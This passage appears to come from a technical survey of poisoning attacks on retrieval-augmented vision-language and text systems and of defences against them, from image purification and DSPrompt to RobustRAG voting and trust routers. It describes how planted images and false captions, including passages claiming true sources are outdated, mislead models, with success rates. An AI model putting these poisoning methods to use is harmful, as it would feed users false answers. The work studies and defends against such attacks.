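Rewording the question mostly fails because the planted text still matches its meaning and the user's photograph doesn't change. The one large drop, on InfoSeek, came from an attack that relied heavily on the question's exact wording. When the researchers left the question out of those planted texts, the texts' share of retrieval places fell from 97% to 42%. On OVEN, where rewording made almost no difference, the share fell only from 95% to 71%.

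### Removing duplicates

Attackers often plant several entries per question, so an operator can look for repeats. *Poisoned-MRAG* tests a filter that deletes images with the same cryptographic hash. When the attacker planted five copies of the user's photograph, the filter left only one. The ASR on InfoSeek fell from 98% to 54% and accuracy rose from 2% to 42%, but on OVEN the ASR fell only from 96% to 78%. The attack therefore still succeeded on more than half of the questions with a single false entry among the three that the generator read.

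The filter had no effect on the altered pictures because each was different. It would also miss a copied photograph with one changed pixel. Comparing embeddings would catch such copies, but it might also delete genuine photographs of the same church taken from the same spot. Yu and colleagues tried removing duplicate texts, but this had no effect because a model had written each planted text separately and no two were the same.

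### Searching in a different way

*Poisoned-MRAG* also tests its attacks against different search methods, using 20 questions. One method merges the top three results from each search.

| Search | Clean accuracy | ASR, altered picture | ASR, copied photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph and question together | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Photograph only | 35% | 60% | 85% |
| Question only | 15% | 75% | 40% |
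| Separate searches, merged | 60% | 65% | 85% |

Even with so few questions, the changes clearly did more harm than good. Dropping the photograph or the question removes one of the matches the attacker prepared, but the true entry depends on that match too. Merging had the best clean retention, at 63%, but the attack success rate was still at least 65%.

### Cleaning the pictures

Purification is meant to remove the faint noise that some attackers add to a picture and then restore the picture's content with an image-generating model. *Poisoned-MRAG* purified all 335,135 images in the OVEN knowledge base as well as the planted ones. The ASR of the altered pictures fell by 66 points, the largest effect of any defence in that paper. The copied photographs contained no noise to remove, and their ASR fell by only four points.

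Purification also damaged genuine images, lowering clean accuracy from 82% to 70%. It took about 23 hours on four A100 GPUs, or roughly one GPU-second per image. At that rate, purifying two million images would take about 550 GPU-hours. Many companies could afford that as a one-off cost, so the lost accuracy is probably the bigger obstacle.

Yu and colleagues tried a method that needs less computation, randomly resizing and padding images before encoding them. The attack success rate rose from 87% to 88% on Encyclopedic-VQA and from 83% to 86% on InfoSeek. They suggest that the defence failed because they had aimed the planted images at the centre of a group of similar images, so a match didn't depend on the exact pixels of any one image.

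### Looking for forged pictures and false captions

Liang and colleagues tested two kinds of filter on 180 of their altered pictures. TruFor, a forgery detector, blocked seven of them (3.89%). The 180 pictures had an average score of 0.109, far below the detector's threshold of 0.5.

The other filter checks text. GPT-5.4 wrote a caption for each picture, then one model checked the caption for attempts to manipulate the system and another checked the caption's facts on the web. This blocked only 22.78% of the false pictures, because captions often leave out the altered detail.

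The same text check blocked every PoisonedEye entry in the sample, because that attack's text contains an instruction to the model. It also blocked many entries from the attacks by Zou et al. and Ha et al., which state the false answer openly. For example, a fact-checker might well catch a caption that names the wrong architect for Dominus Flevit if it could find the right name online. The PoisonedEye result is weaker evidence of the check's reliability than it looks, because an attacker could replace the instruction with an ordinary false statement.

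The results of these tests do not include the number of genuine pictures the filters would reject. That number matters because almost every entry in a real knowledge base is genuine. In a base of two million entries, a filter with a false-alarm rate of 1% would reject about 20,000 genuine entries to catch a handful of planted ones.

Edemacu and Shokri measured the similarity between each picture and its caption to test whether false captions fit less well than true ones, but the scores for the two groups overlapped almost completely. The overlap is partly by design, since the attack discards any candidate caption whose similarity to the picture is below a set threshold. Even without that filter, similarity would be a weak test for many encyclopedic facts. For example, a caption about Dominus Flevit fits a picture of the church about equally well whichever architect it names.

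One paper suggests comparing several retrievers and distrusting entries on which they disagree, but its own results give some reason to doubt this defense. On WebQA, three of the retrievers it tested each returned the false caption for roughly nine in ten questions. If all three were tested with the same captions, they must all have returned the false one for at least 72% of questions, and the filter would have found no disagreement on those questions.

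### How DSPrompt changes the retriever

In adversarial training, engineers train an encoder on altered pictures so that it learns to resist them. Yu and colleagues considered this unsuitable for large systems because it takes a lot of computation, tends to reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures and may not work against new kinds of attack. DSPrompt, by Liu and colleagues, is a much lighter version.

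Making the encoder less sensitive to tiny changes in pixels should lower the scores of altered pictures, which score highly because the encoder overreacts to those changes. Genuine entries score highly because their content matches the question, so their scores should stay nearly the same.

DSPrompt leaves the encoder's original weights frozen and adds soft prompts, which are short lists of trainable numbers that the encoder processes like extra words or pieces of an image. At each layer, the system inserts the prompts, lets them influence the rest of the input, and removes them before the next layer. If the encoder has L layers, layer ℓ receives

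$$m_\ell=2^{\lceil 3\ell/L\rceil-1}$$

prompts. This means one per layer in the first third of the encoder, two in the middle third and four in the last, or 28 in a 12-layer encoder. The later layers get more because they do most of the matching between pictures and text. The prompts add less than 1% to the retriever's parameters.

Training is a contest between the prompts and a simulated attacker. For each of 5,000 training questions, the attacker looks for the planted entry that scores highest with the retriever as it stands. The prompts then change to push that entry down, and the attacker makes a new one against the improved retriever. If θ stands for the prompts and s_θ for the resulting similarity score, the training solves

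$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\mathcal L(\theta;q,d^+,\tilde d)\big],\qquad \tilde d=\arg\max_{d}\ s_\theta(q,d)$$

where q is the question, d⁺ its clean entry, and d̃ the best planted entry within the limits on changes to the picture and text. The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{rank}}+0.5\,\mathcal L_{\text{reverse}}+\mathcal L_{\text{anchor}}$$

The ranking loss for one question is

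$$\mathcal L_{\text{rank}}=-\log\frac{e^{s_\theta(q,d^+)/\tau}}{e^{s_\theta(q,d^+)/\tau}+\sum_{d\in\mathcal N}e^{s_\theta(q,d)/\tau}},\qquad \tau=0.07$$

where 𝒩 contains the planted entries and the clean entries for other questions. It falls as the clean entry's score rises above the others. The reverse loss matches entries to questions in the same way, which discourages hubs. The anchor loss preserves ordinary search results. It is the squared distance between the old and new embeddings of clean questions and entries, so it penalises the prompts for moving them.

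On Places365, a collection of photographs of places, the average similarity of planted entries to the query fell from 0.68 to 0.53 after training, while that of clean entries fell only from 0.67 to 0.64. For one clean entry and one planted entry with these average similarities, the ranking loss would fall from 0.77 to 0.19.

The training has no independent record of which entry is correct. It treats the original retriever's top clean result as correct, so when that result is the wrong article, training tunes the prompts to favour it too.

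### What DSPrompt achieved

Liu and colleagues tested DSPrompt against three published attacks and compared it with RoCLIP. RoCLIP is a 2023 method for training encoders on untrusted image-caption pairs, and they adapted it for search. The adapted version pairs each retrieved image with the best-fitting text in the knowledge base and then ranks the results again. This can separate a planted image from its false text.

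The last two columns of the table apply only to DSPrompt. "Relevance kept" is the total similarity of DSPrompt's top three results to the question, divided by the same total for the original retriever. Both totals use the original encoder's similarity scores. "Same answer" is the share of questions that the system answered the same way as it did with clean sources.

| Test | ASR, no defence | ASR, RoCLIP | ASR, DSPrompt | Relevance kept | Same answer |
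|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedEye on Places365 | 81.2% | 26.0% | 6.7% | 98.8% | 93.2% |
| PoisonedEye on ImageNet | 62.7% | 32.3% | 4.4% | 99.2% | 95.4% |
| Global attack of Ha and colleagues on WebQA | 87.0% | 38.0% | 0.6% | 69.5% | 80.2% |
| Altered pictures from *Poisoned-MRAG* on InfoSeek | 60.0% | 58.0% | 12.0% | 92.9% | 70.0% |

InfoSeek is the most relevant test for encyclopedic questions. The attack succeeded on six of 50 questions, an ASR of 12% with a 95% interval of 6% to 24%, so the improvement is real but its size is uncertain. A planted entry still reached the top three for nine questions (18%). If all six successes came from those nine, the generator gave the target answer two-thirds of the time when it received a false entry. DSPrompt changes only the retriever, so it doesn't help once a false entry has been retrieved.

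DSPrompt changed the search most on WebQA, where it kept 69.5% of the relevance as measured by the original encoder, compared with 74.7% for RoCLIP. These percentages reflect how similar the results are to the question, not how many entries stayed the same. Even unrelated entries usually have some similarity to a question, so a ratio as low as 69.5% suggests that the new results were often much less relevant. With DSPrompt, the system still gave the same answer as before for about 80% of the questions, so the damage to answers may have been smaller than the relevance score suggests.

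Neither measure shows how often the system is correct. A system that repeats an earlier mistake still counts as giving the same answer. Liu and colleagues do not report how many questions the defended system answers correctly with a clean knowledge base, so its clean retention is unknown.

DSPrompt worked about equally well whether the attacker planted one entry or ten, with an ASR of 6.7% on Places365 in both cases. The exact position of the prompts in the encoder also mattered little. In a smaller test with shorter training, the ASR fell from 66% to between 12% and 18%, whichever third of the encoder held the prompts. DSPrompt nearly doubled the average time per question, from 3.6 to 6.7 seconds, while RoCLIP raised it to 11.1 seconds. The operator also has to re-encode the whole knowledge base once.

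### What an informed attacker might do

None of the attackers in the tests adapted to DSPrompt. An attacker with a copy of the trained prompts could fit new pictures to the defended retriever and search for longer than the simulated attacker did. Nobody has reported how well such an attack would work.

The comparison with RoCLIP is also uneven. RoCLIP was tested against the version of PoisonedEye built to evade it, in which the planted text matches the planted image especially well. DSPrompt was not tested against any attack designed to defeat it.

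Liu and colleagues describe the attacks on WebQA and InfoSeek as unseen, because the training attacker imitates only PoisonedEye. But some of the training texts use the same device as Ha and colleagues, a caption that says the entry is relevant to the question. The planted picture on WebQA also started as random noise, with no limit on how strange it could look. Both may have made the WebQA attack easier to push down, which would help explain the 0.6%.

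The tests also leave out the copied photograph from *Poisoned-MRAG*. A genuine picture of Dominus Flevit paired with a false text contains no noise for the encoder to ignore, and it really does resemble the user's photograph. DSPrompt might learn to recognise suspicious wording, but a short, plain sentence naming the wrong architect would give it little to detect. The best evidence for the strongest defence so far therefore comes from tests on altered pictures, which an attacker doesn't always need.

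Another recent defence, IRAG (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind HV-Attack), compares several references for each question. Liu and colleagues describe it as checking images, checking whether image and text match, and separating out hazardous entries. According to Liang and colleagues, it isolates the retrieved entries from one another to limit the influence of false text. Neither Liu's team nor Liang's tested IRAG. Because it needs several references per question, it could be seriously limited when a subject, such as a small church, has only one article.

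### Filters from text-only systems

Text-only systems have more developed filters. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, place three checks between the retriever and the generator:

- The clustering check encodes the retrieved passages with another encoder, sorts them into three groups by similarity and keeps the largest group.
- The wording check removes passages whose opening words repeat the question.
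- The contradiction check has a language model answer the question from memory and removes passages that clearly contradict its answer. If the model is unsure, the passage stays.

The checks were tested against Zou and colleagues' attack, with 50 retrieved passages and five planted ones per question. The table shows results for 100 items from Natural Questions. The middle column is for an attacker who has the retriever's weights and can use them to avoid repeating the question in the planted passages.

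| Checks in use | ASR, question repeated | ASR, retriever's weights known | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | about 74% | – |
| Clustering | 33% | 57% | 13 ms |
| Wording | 4% | about 71% | 8 ms |
| Clustering and wording | 3% | 53% | 12 ms |
| Clustering and contradiction | 11% | 27.8% | 2.3 s |
| All three | 9% | 27.8% | 15.2 s |

The best result comes almost entirely from the wording check, which is also the easiest to evade. Bin Munir and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the design and rewords the question in the planted text. Nearly all the planted passages still reached the top 50. The clustering and wording checks then left an ASR of 32%, and adding the contradiction check lowered it to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%. This test goes further than the DSPrompt tests, but it did not include attackers who also know the second encoder or the filter's thresholds.

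Each check would need changes before it could protect a photograph search. The clustering check needs many entries to sort, and attacks succeeded 85% to 93% of the time when the retriever returned only five passages. Systems that search by photograph often return between three and 20 entries. If an attacker plants five entries about a church that has one genuine article, the planted entries could also form the largest group, and the filter would then keep them and discard the genuine article. An operator would at least need to retrieve more entries.

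To detect a copied photograph, the image version of the wording check would flag stored pictures almost identical to the user's. But a user who uploads a well-known picture from Wikipedia would also trigger the check, and the system might then discard the correct article.

The contradiction check helps only when the model can answer the question without the retrieved passages. Bin Munir and colleagues asked ten questions about events after the model's training, and the model abstained from judging the passages every time. This kept true passages but gave no protection against poisoned ones. The model would probably also abstain on passages about a small church. The check can also remove true passages. On HotpotQA's multi-article questions, adding it to the clustering and wording checks raised the ASR from 12% to 31%.

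RAGPart and RAGMask, two text-only defences presented at AAAI 2026, work inside the retriever. RAGPart divides documents into parts to limit the influence of planted text. RAGMask hides words one at a time and looks for those whose removal sharply changes the document's similarity to the question, since an attacker may have added them only to get the document retrieved. Their developers report lower attack success across four attacks and four retrievers, with little harm to ordinary searches.

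RAGMask could hide small areas of a picture instead of words. This might expose a suspicious patch, but the noise in most of these attacks covers the whole picture, so hiding one area may not change the score much. Hiding part of a copied photograph would affect its score just as it would for any genuine one.

### Control over who adds entries

Restricting who can add entries would stop many of these attacks before they reached the retriever, but many useful sources accept contributions from the public. Restricting only who can add images would still let in false captions.

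Human review is another option. *Poisoned-MRAG* assumes that strict moderators would notice a copied photograph paired with unrelated text, so it makes altered pictures that fit their text. None of the attack papers tests this assumption with real moderators, who would have to look up a detail such as an architect's name to find that it was false.

Delaying new material has better support. An operator could wait before adding it to the knowledge base, as Carlini and colleagues suggested for Wikipedia's snapshots, so that editors have time to revert bad edits. This protects frequently edited articles better than rarely edited ones, and it doesn't stop false edits that nobody notices.

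A provenance record stores where an entry came from, who added it and when, often with a hash to show that the entry has not changed since. This would let an operator delete everything from a dishonest account, or limit how many entries a new account can add on one subject. The limit could hinder attacks that need five entries, but not those that need one. None of these teams tested how much provenance rules would reduce attack success. Even a complete and accurate record doesn't guarantee that an entry is true, because a dishonest seller could upload a false description from a verified account.

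## Can the model answer correctly with poison among its sources?

Some false entries will get past any filter, so several teams have tried to make the generator answer correctly despite them. This works when enough true passages accompany the false one, or when the model can already answer without retrieval. A further search can also help if the knowledge base contains better evidence. A question about an obscure subject, such as a little-known church, may meet none of these conditions. Researchers have tested most of these defences on text-only systems.

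### Answering from each passage separately

When a generator reads all its passages at once, one false passage can affect how it uses the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, a text-only defence that keeps the passages apart. The model answers the question from each passage separately, or replies that it doesn't know, so a false passage can spoil only its own answer. A separate step then combines the answers.

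For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a vote. Free-text answers are harder to combine, because "Barluzzi" and "the architect was Antonio Barluzzi" are the same answer in different words, so RobustRAG has two methods for them. One collects keywords from the answers, counts each keyword at most once per passage, drops the rare ones and has the model answer from the rest. The other builds the answer word by word, adding up the probabilities that the model gives each possible next word after reading each passage. A probability can't exceed 1, so one false passage can add at most 1 to any word's total.

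These limits allow a mathematical guarantee. Suppose the attacker controls f of the k retrieved passages. Let v₁ and v₂ be the votes for the leading answer and the runner-up among the k − f clean passages. The attacker can't change the result if

$$v_1-v_2>f$$

because f false passages can give the runner-up at most f extra votes. If the leading answer is also correct, the question is certified: the system will answer it correctly whatever the f passages contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. The certificate doesn't cover an attacker who gets more than f passages retrieved. It is also a way to evaluate the defence on questions with known answers, so a user can't check it for a new question.

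Xiang and colleagues tested 100 questions from each question-answering dataset, with ten web passages per question, one of which the attacker controlled. With Mistral-7B as the generator, the system answered 81% of multiple-choice news questions correctly without an attack, and 71% were certified. On the short-answer version, the keyword method answered 71% correctly, compared with 69% for ordinary lookup, but only 38% were certified. On Natural Questions, it answered 61% correctly, and 26% were certified.

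The certified share is a worst case, and real attacks may do less damage. Against the attack by Zou and colleagues, the keyword method answered 72% of the short-answer news questions correctly, and the attack success rate fell from 80% to 15%.

### A vote over five passages

Suppose a system retrieves five passages to find out who designed Dominus Flevit, and each planted passage names the same wrong architect.

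| Passages | Votes for Barluzzi | Votes for the wrong name | No answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three true, two poisoned | 3 | 2 | 0 | Barluzzi |
| One true, four poisoned | 1 | 4 | 0 | Wrong name |
| One true, two poisoned, two about other churches | 1 | 2 | 2 | Wrong name |

With two poisoned passages and three true ones, the system gives the right answer. The certificate applies because the right answer's lead among the clean passages is three, which is greater than the number of poisoned passages. If one of the true passages did not mention the architect, the lead would be only two and the attacker could force a tie.

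With four poisoned passages, voting makes the wrong answer certain. This is close to what happened in *Spa-VLM*, where planted texts made up about 85% of the selected texts on Encyclopedic-VQA. If the system selected five texts per question, that is an average of 4.25. Let x be the share of questions for which at most two of the five were planted. The planted share for those questions is at most 0.4, and for the others it is at most 1, so

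$$0.85\le0.4x+1(1-x),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad x\le0.25$$

A vote could therefore have given the correct answer to at most a quarter of the questions, and only if nearly every clean text had contained that answer.

The last row of the table is a more ordinary case. Two planted passages are enough because only one of the other passages names the architect. Retrieving more passages would help if other articles also named him, but for a small church they may not. Xiang and colleagues do not try to protect questions for which the useful true passages do not outnumber the false ones.

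RobustRAG's keyword method has a related weakness. With the settings for short answers, it keeps a keyword that appears in at least min(0.2n, 3) answers, where n is the number of passages that produced an answer. When n is five or less, this threshold is at most 1, so the method keeps every keyword. If one true passage and one false one name different architects and the others produce no answer, the model receives both names and has to choose between them.

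### What separate answers cost when nothing is poisoned

RobustRAG lost little accuracy on clean text, but voting did badly in a test with photographs. Kim and colleagues included a simple version as a baseline, in which a VLM answered from each of five entries separately and the system kept the most frequent answer. With the 38-billion-parameter InternVL-2.5, voting scored 13.8% on InfoSeek, compared with 20.7% when the model read only the top entry and 13.3% without retrieval, so voting removed almost all the benefit of retrieval. On single-hop Encyclopedic-VQA questions, voting scored 22.6%, compared with 37.5% for the top entry alone.

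Most of the five entries were probably about the wrong subject, and their votes outnumbered those from entries about the right one. Letting the model decline to answer, as RobustRAG does, should help, but only if the model can recognise when an article is about a different church.

Questions that require facts from several articles are another problem, because no single passage contains the whole answer. In a test by Bin Munir and colleagues, a simplified RobustRAG with a strict threshold cut the ASR on HotpotQA to 1% but answered only 5% of the questions correctly. Two-hop questions in Encyclopedic-VQA would presumably cause a similar problem.

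RobustRAG adds a moderate amount of computation, taking between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as ordinary lookup. It generates ten separate answers, but the increase is less than tenfold because each call reads only one short passage. A VLM would also have to process the photograph in every call, unless the system could reuse that work.

### Choosing between the sources and the model's own knowledge

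A system can also decide whether to use passages at all, instead of combining them. *Trust Before Fusion* (Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov, 2026) introduces QIMG-7, a benchmark that tests this. Its 110 questions come from four datasets and ask for several sentences of factual text, such as a short biography. Each question appears in 16 versions, which pair true or false text with either a genuine picture or one of seven kinds of misleading picture, such as those with false captions, edited scenes or false statements written into the image. The model receives this evidence directly, so the test does not involve a retriever.

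A language model scored each answer against trusted evidence: 1 if supported, 0.5 if partly supported, 0.25 if uncertain and 0 if unsupported. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers in the main test. When it used both text and pictures, its average score fell from 0.908 with true text to 0.490 with false text. The table compares this with other ways of answering. The balanced score is the average of the true-text and false-text scores.

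| Method | True text | False text | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieved evidence | 0.768 | 0.765 | 0.766 |
| Text only | 0.920 | 0.430 | 0.675 |
| Text and picture | 0.908 | 0.490 | 0.699 |
| Answer-Consensus | 0.908 | 0.481 | 0.695 |
| Cascaded Router | 0.858 | 0.730 | 0.794 |
| TextTrust | 0.836 | 0.765 | 0.800 |
| Soft-Conductor | 0.875 | 0.732 | 0.804 |
| Field-Selector | 0.881 | 0.751 | 0.816 |

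The last five methods choose among three answers from the same model: one without evidence, one from the text, and one from the text and picture. Answer-Consensus picks the answer whose wording is most similar to the other two. Two of the three answers rely on the false text, so this method fails just as a vote does when too many passages are poisoned.

The other four are routers, in which a model judges the evidence. Eletter and colleagues call their approach source-aware trust resolution, and Field-Selector is its most successful version. It reads the three answers, the text and the picture's caption, then rates the text. If it rates the text as conflicting, weak or suspicious, it uses the answer produced without evidence. Otherwise it uses whichever answer the judging model proposes. Soft-Conductor can also combine the answers, while the Cascaded Router judges only the evidence.

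TextTrust, a simpler method, reads only the question and the text, then uses either the text-based answer or the one without evidence. Its balanced score was 0.800, compared with 0.816 for Field-Selector. The gap before rounding was 1.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.6 to 3.6, so the test does not establish that Field-Selector is better overall. The gap also does not measure the value of looking at pictures, because Field-Selector's judging model receives picture captions and the three answers but not the pictures.

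Field-Selector does have a clearer advantage when the text is true, by 4.5 points with an interval from 1.5 to 8.0. That matters because the balanced score assumes that half of all questions come with false text. If q is the share that do, the average scores are

$$\begin{aligned}\text{text and picture, no router}&=0.908-0.418q\\\text{Field-Selector}&=0.881-0.130q\end{aligned}$$

Field-Selector raises the average score only when q exceeds about 9%, and TextTrust only when q exceeds about 21%. A typical attack affects far fewer than 9% of questions, so either router would probably lower the average score of a system under attack. An operator might still accept the loss if one planted falsehood could do serious harm.

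Compared with answering once, the TextTrust router also needs one extra model call, and the Field-Selector router needs three. Their success depends on the judging model. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Field-Selector raised the score on false text from 0.287 to 0.607 but lowered the score on true text from 0.845 to 0.611. With Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, it lowered the score on false text from 0.376 to 0.255.

The user types these questions without supplying a photograph, and the pictures are extra evidence that the model rarely needs. So it is unsurprising that misleading pictures changed the average score by at most 2.6 points when the text was true. In a system that searches by photograph, however, a misleading picture can determine which text the model receives.

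### When the model has too little knowledge to fall back on

The routers mostly succeeded by ignoring the evidence. When the text was false, Field-Selector fell back on the answer given without evidence 98.9% of the time, and TextTrust did so every time. GPT-4o mini could answer these questions fairly well without evidence, which made the fallback useful and probably made the false text easier to recognise.

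Encyclopedic questions about photographs are much harder to answer this way. *CC-VQA* reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 23.7% of InfoSeek questions correctly without lookup and 41.8% with ordinary lookup. On single-hop Encyclopedic-VQA questions, the figures were 21.7% and 36.7%. Even a router that detected every false entry on InfoSeek would therefore score only about 24% on poisoned questions if it always fell back on this model's parametric knowledge.

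Such a model would also have little basis for detecting the false entry. Declining to answer would be safer than guessing, but neither benchmark gives credit for that.

### Conflicting passages on the visual benchmarks

Several methods try to answer more accurately when search results mix good and bad passages. Their accuracy tests on Encyclopedic-VQA and InfoSeek used ordinary retrieval, where most bad passages are about the wrong subject, and not planted passages. The table compares each method with the same model using simpler decoding or ordinary lookup. Scores are comparable only within a row, because models and knowledge bases differ between rows.

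| Method and model | InfoSeek, before | InfoSeek, after | Encyclopedic-VQA single-hop, before | Encyclopedic-VQA single-hop, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CC-VQA*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.8% | 45.1% | 36.7% | 41.4% |
| REAL, Qwen3-VL-8B | 38.7% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 45.5% |
| Relevance-aware contrastive decoding, InternVL-2.5 | 22.3% | 22.9% | 40.9% | 41.4% |

Qi, Xu and colleagues (2024) made an earlier attempt with RoRA-VLM, mixing irrelevant material into the training examples so that the generator would learn to ignore it. RoRA-VLM scored 25.1% on InfoSeek's unseen questions and 27.3% on its unseen entities, while LLaVA-1.5, the kind of model it builds on, scored below 10% on both without retrieval. Much of the gain presumably came from adding retrieval.

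*CC-VQA* uses the photograph to settle disagreements between passages. The VLM first writes a passage about the question from its training alone, which is treated like a retrieved passage. It then describes which visible features support each passage's answer and summarises where the passages conflict. If two passages describe different mushrooms, for example, the stem in the photograph may show which one applies. The method also gives more weight to sentences that closely match the question and photograph. On a sample of 10,000 InfoSeek questions, the paper's measure of correct answers made wrong by retrieval fell from 10.53% to 7.69%.

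This should help when a planted entry describes the wrong species or building, but probably not when only the architect's name is false. The sentence weighting could even help the attacker, because the attacker writes the planted text to match the question.

*REAL* (Ye, Mao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a more precise definition of conflict. Two passages conflict only if they disagree about a fact the model needs to reach the answer. For the architect question, two different names would count, but two different opening dates would not. The researchers trained a detector on examples in which GPT-4o rewrote true Wikipedia paragraphs to contradict the originals.

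When the model writes its answer, it calculates scores for the next word twice, once with the original photograph and once with its pieces shuffled. The shuffled version makes it harder to check the text against the picture, so its scores depend more on the conflicting text. If L is the list of scores with the original photograph and L′ the list with the shuffled one, the final scores are

$$L_{\text{final}}=L-\alpha\odot\frac{L\cdot L'}{\lVert L'\rVert^2}\,L'$$

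The symbol ⊙ means each word has its own weight α, which is larger for words that the detector links to the facts needed for the answer. The formula leaves out a small constant that prevents division by zero. Accurate detection matters because replacing half of the detected facts with irrelevant words lowered InfoSeek accuracy from 44.1% to 40.3%.

REAL came closest to testing poisoning, because its rewritten paragraphs closely resemble planted passages. Using Qwen3-VL-8B, its detector had an F1 score, which penalizes both missed conflicts and false alarms, of 99.1 out of 100 on these paragraphs and 74.8 on a dataset of unfamiliar conflicts. But Ye and colleagues did not measure whether the full system still answered correctly when given such a paragraph. The extra decoding takes at most 1.3 times as long as ordinary decoding.

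Relevance-aware contrastive decoding, by Kim and colleagues, relies on the retriever's scores. The model predicts the next word separately for each entry, and the system adds up the predictions with different weights. Let rⱼ be an entry's relative retrieval score divided by that of the top entry. With the settings for InfoSeek, its weight is

$$\alpha_j=5r_j-1$$

The top entry therefore gets a weight of 4, and any entry with r below 0.2 gets a negative weight, which pushes the answer away from the one that entry supports. Negative weights help when low-ranked entries are irrelevant. The system also includes a prediction made without any entry, for which r is 0 and the weight is −1.

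These weights could make poisoning worse. If the planted entry about Dominus Flevit ranks first and the true article has an r of 0.8, the planted entry gets a weight of 4 and the true article gets 3. If the true article has an r of only 0.1, its weight is −0.5, which makes the system less likely to name Barluzzi. The negative weight on the prediction without retrieval also works against any correct answer the model would have given without retrieval. A defence would need some sign of reliability that the attacker can't improve just by matching the query better.

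### Changing how the system searches and reasons

*Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) compared four text-only systems, all using GPT-5-mini, on 921 questions from Natural Questions for which ordinary retrieval found a correct passage in the top ten. It tested two attacks, each of which planted one false passage. One used a plain false statement. The other, CorruptRAG-AK, added the claim that sources giving the true answer were outdated.

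The ordinary system reads ten passages once. The agent can reword its query and search again. In the debate system, ten copies of the model each read one passage, then discuss their answers. The recursive system writes code to search and compare about 2,600 passages from the relevant articles. The attack rates below cover only questions that the system answered correctly with clean sources and for which it received the false passage.

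| System | Clean accuracy | ASR, plain false statement | ASR, CorruptRAG-AK | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% | 6.4 seconds |
| Agent | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% | 11.0 seconds |
| Debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% | – |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% | 79.5 seconds |

One persuasive passage misled the ordinary system on more than 80% of these questions, even though the system normally had nine other passages. The agent cut that rate almost in half, to 43.8%, without losing clean accuracy, and added less than five seconds per question. That rate is still high, but for most users searching again is a more practical defence than the recursive system.

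The recursive system resisted the poison best, but the false passage was one of about 2,600 it read, compared with one of ten for the other systems. The test therefore does not show how much the recursive system's reasoning contributed.

The debate system failed to give a definite answer to 41.4% of the questions even with clean sources. Korn cautions that this version differed from the original design, which may explain part of the problem. Still, the result shows that separating the passages is not enough if the system can't combine the answers well.

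### Searching for evidence to test a claim

An agent may search again without finding anything that resolves the disagreement. To target the extra searches, *Socrates-RAG* (Zhao, Zou and Liu, 2026) lists the competing answers, identifies a fact that would distinguish between them, and searches for that fact. It can then use what it finds to word a second search. If the evidence still doesn't settle the question, it declines to answer.

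For Dominus Flevit, such a system could look up the architect named in each passage and check whether his article lists the church. If an attacker had planted only the false entry about the church, the article on the falsely named architect would not support it. Repeating the original question would be less useful because it might return more planted copies.

The researchers tested the method on 48 text-only cases about fictional people, archives and storage rules. In each case, the first results included several coordinated pages that supported the same false answer, while an official record elsewhere in the collection led to the true one. The comparison system used the same model and could also make two further searches, but wrote ordinary search queries.

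Socrates-RAG answered 45 of the 48 questions correctly, compared with 38 for a system that used ordinary further searches. Only Socrates-RAG was correct on eight questions, and only the other system was correct on one (p = 0.039). Both answered all 24 questions that needed one new record. Of the 24 that needed two records in sequence, Socrates-RAG answered 21 correctly and the other system 14.

RobustRAG, using only the initial pages, gave a wrong answer in all 48 cases. This is a real example of the lost vote, because combining answers can't recover a true answer that no passage contains. The model couldn't fall back on parametric knowledge either, since the facts were invented. In that respect, these cases resemble questions about an obscure church more closely than the QIMG-7 questions do.

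Socrates-RAG improved on ordinary searches, but it wrote about 84% more text and took 60% longer, roughly 25 seconds per question instead of 16. Zhao and colleagues' test also favoured further searching, because every case had a decisive record that a search could reach and the system could recognise as official. The attackers also did not plant pages designed to answer the follow-up queries.

If someone alters the only article that names a church's architect, further searches of the same knowledge base can't recover the name. The system would then have to search elsewhere or decline to answer.
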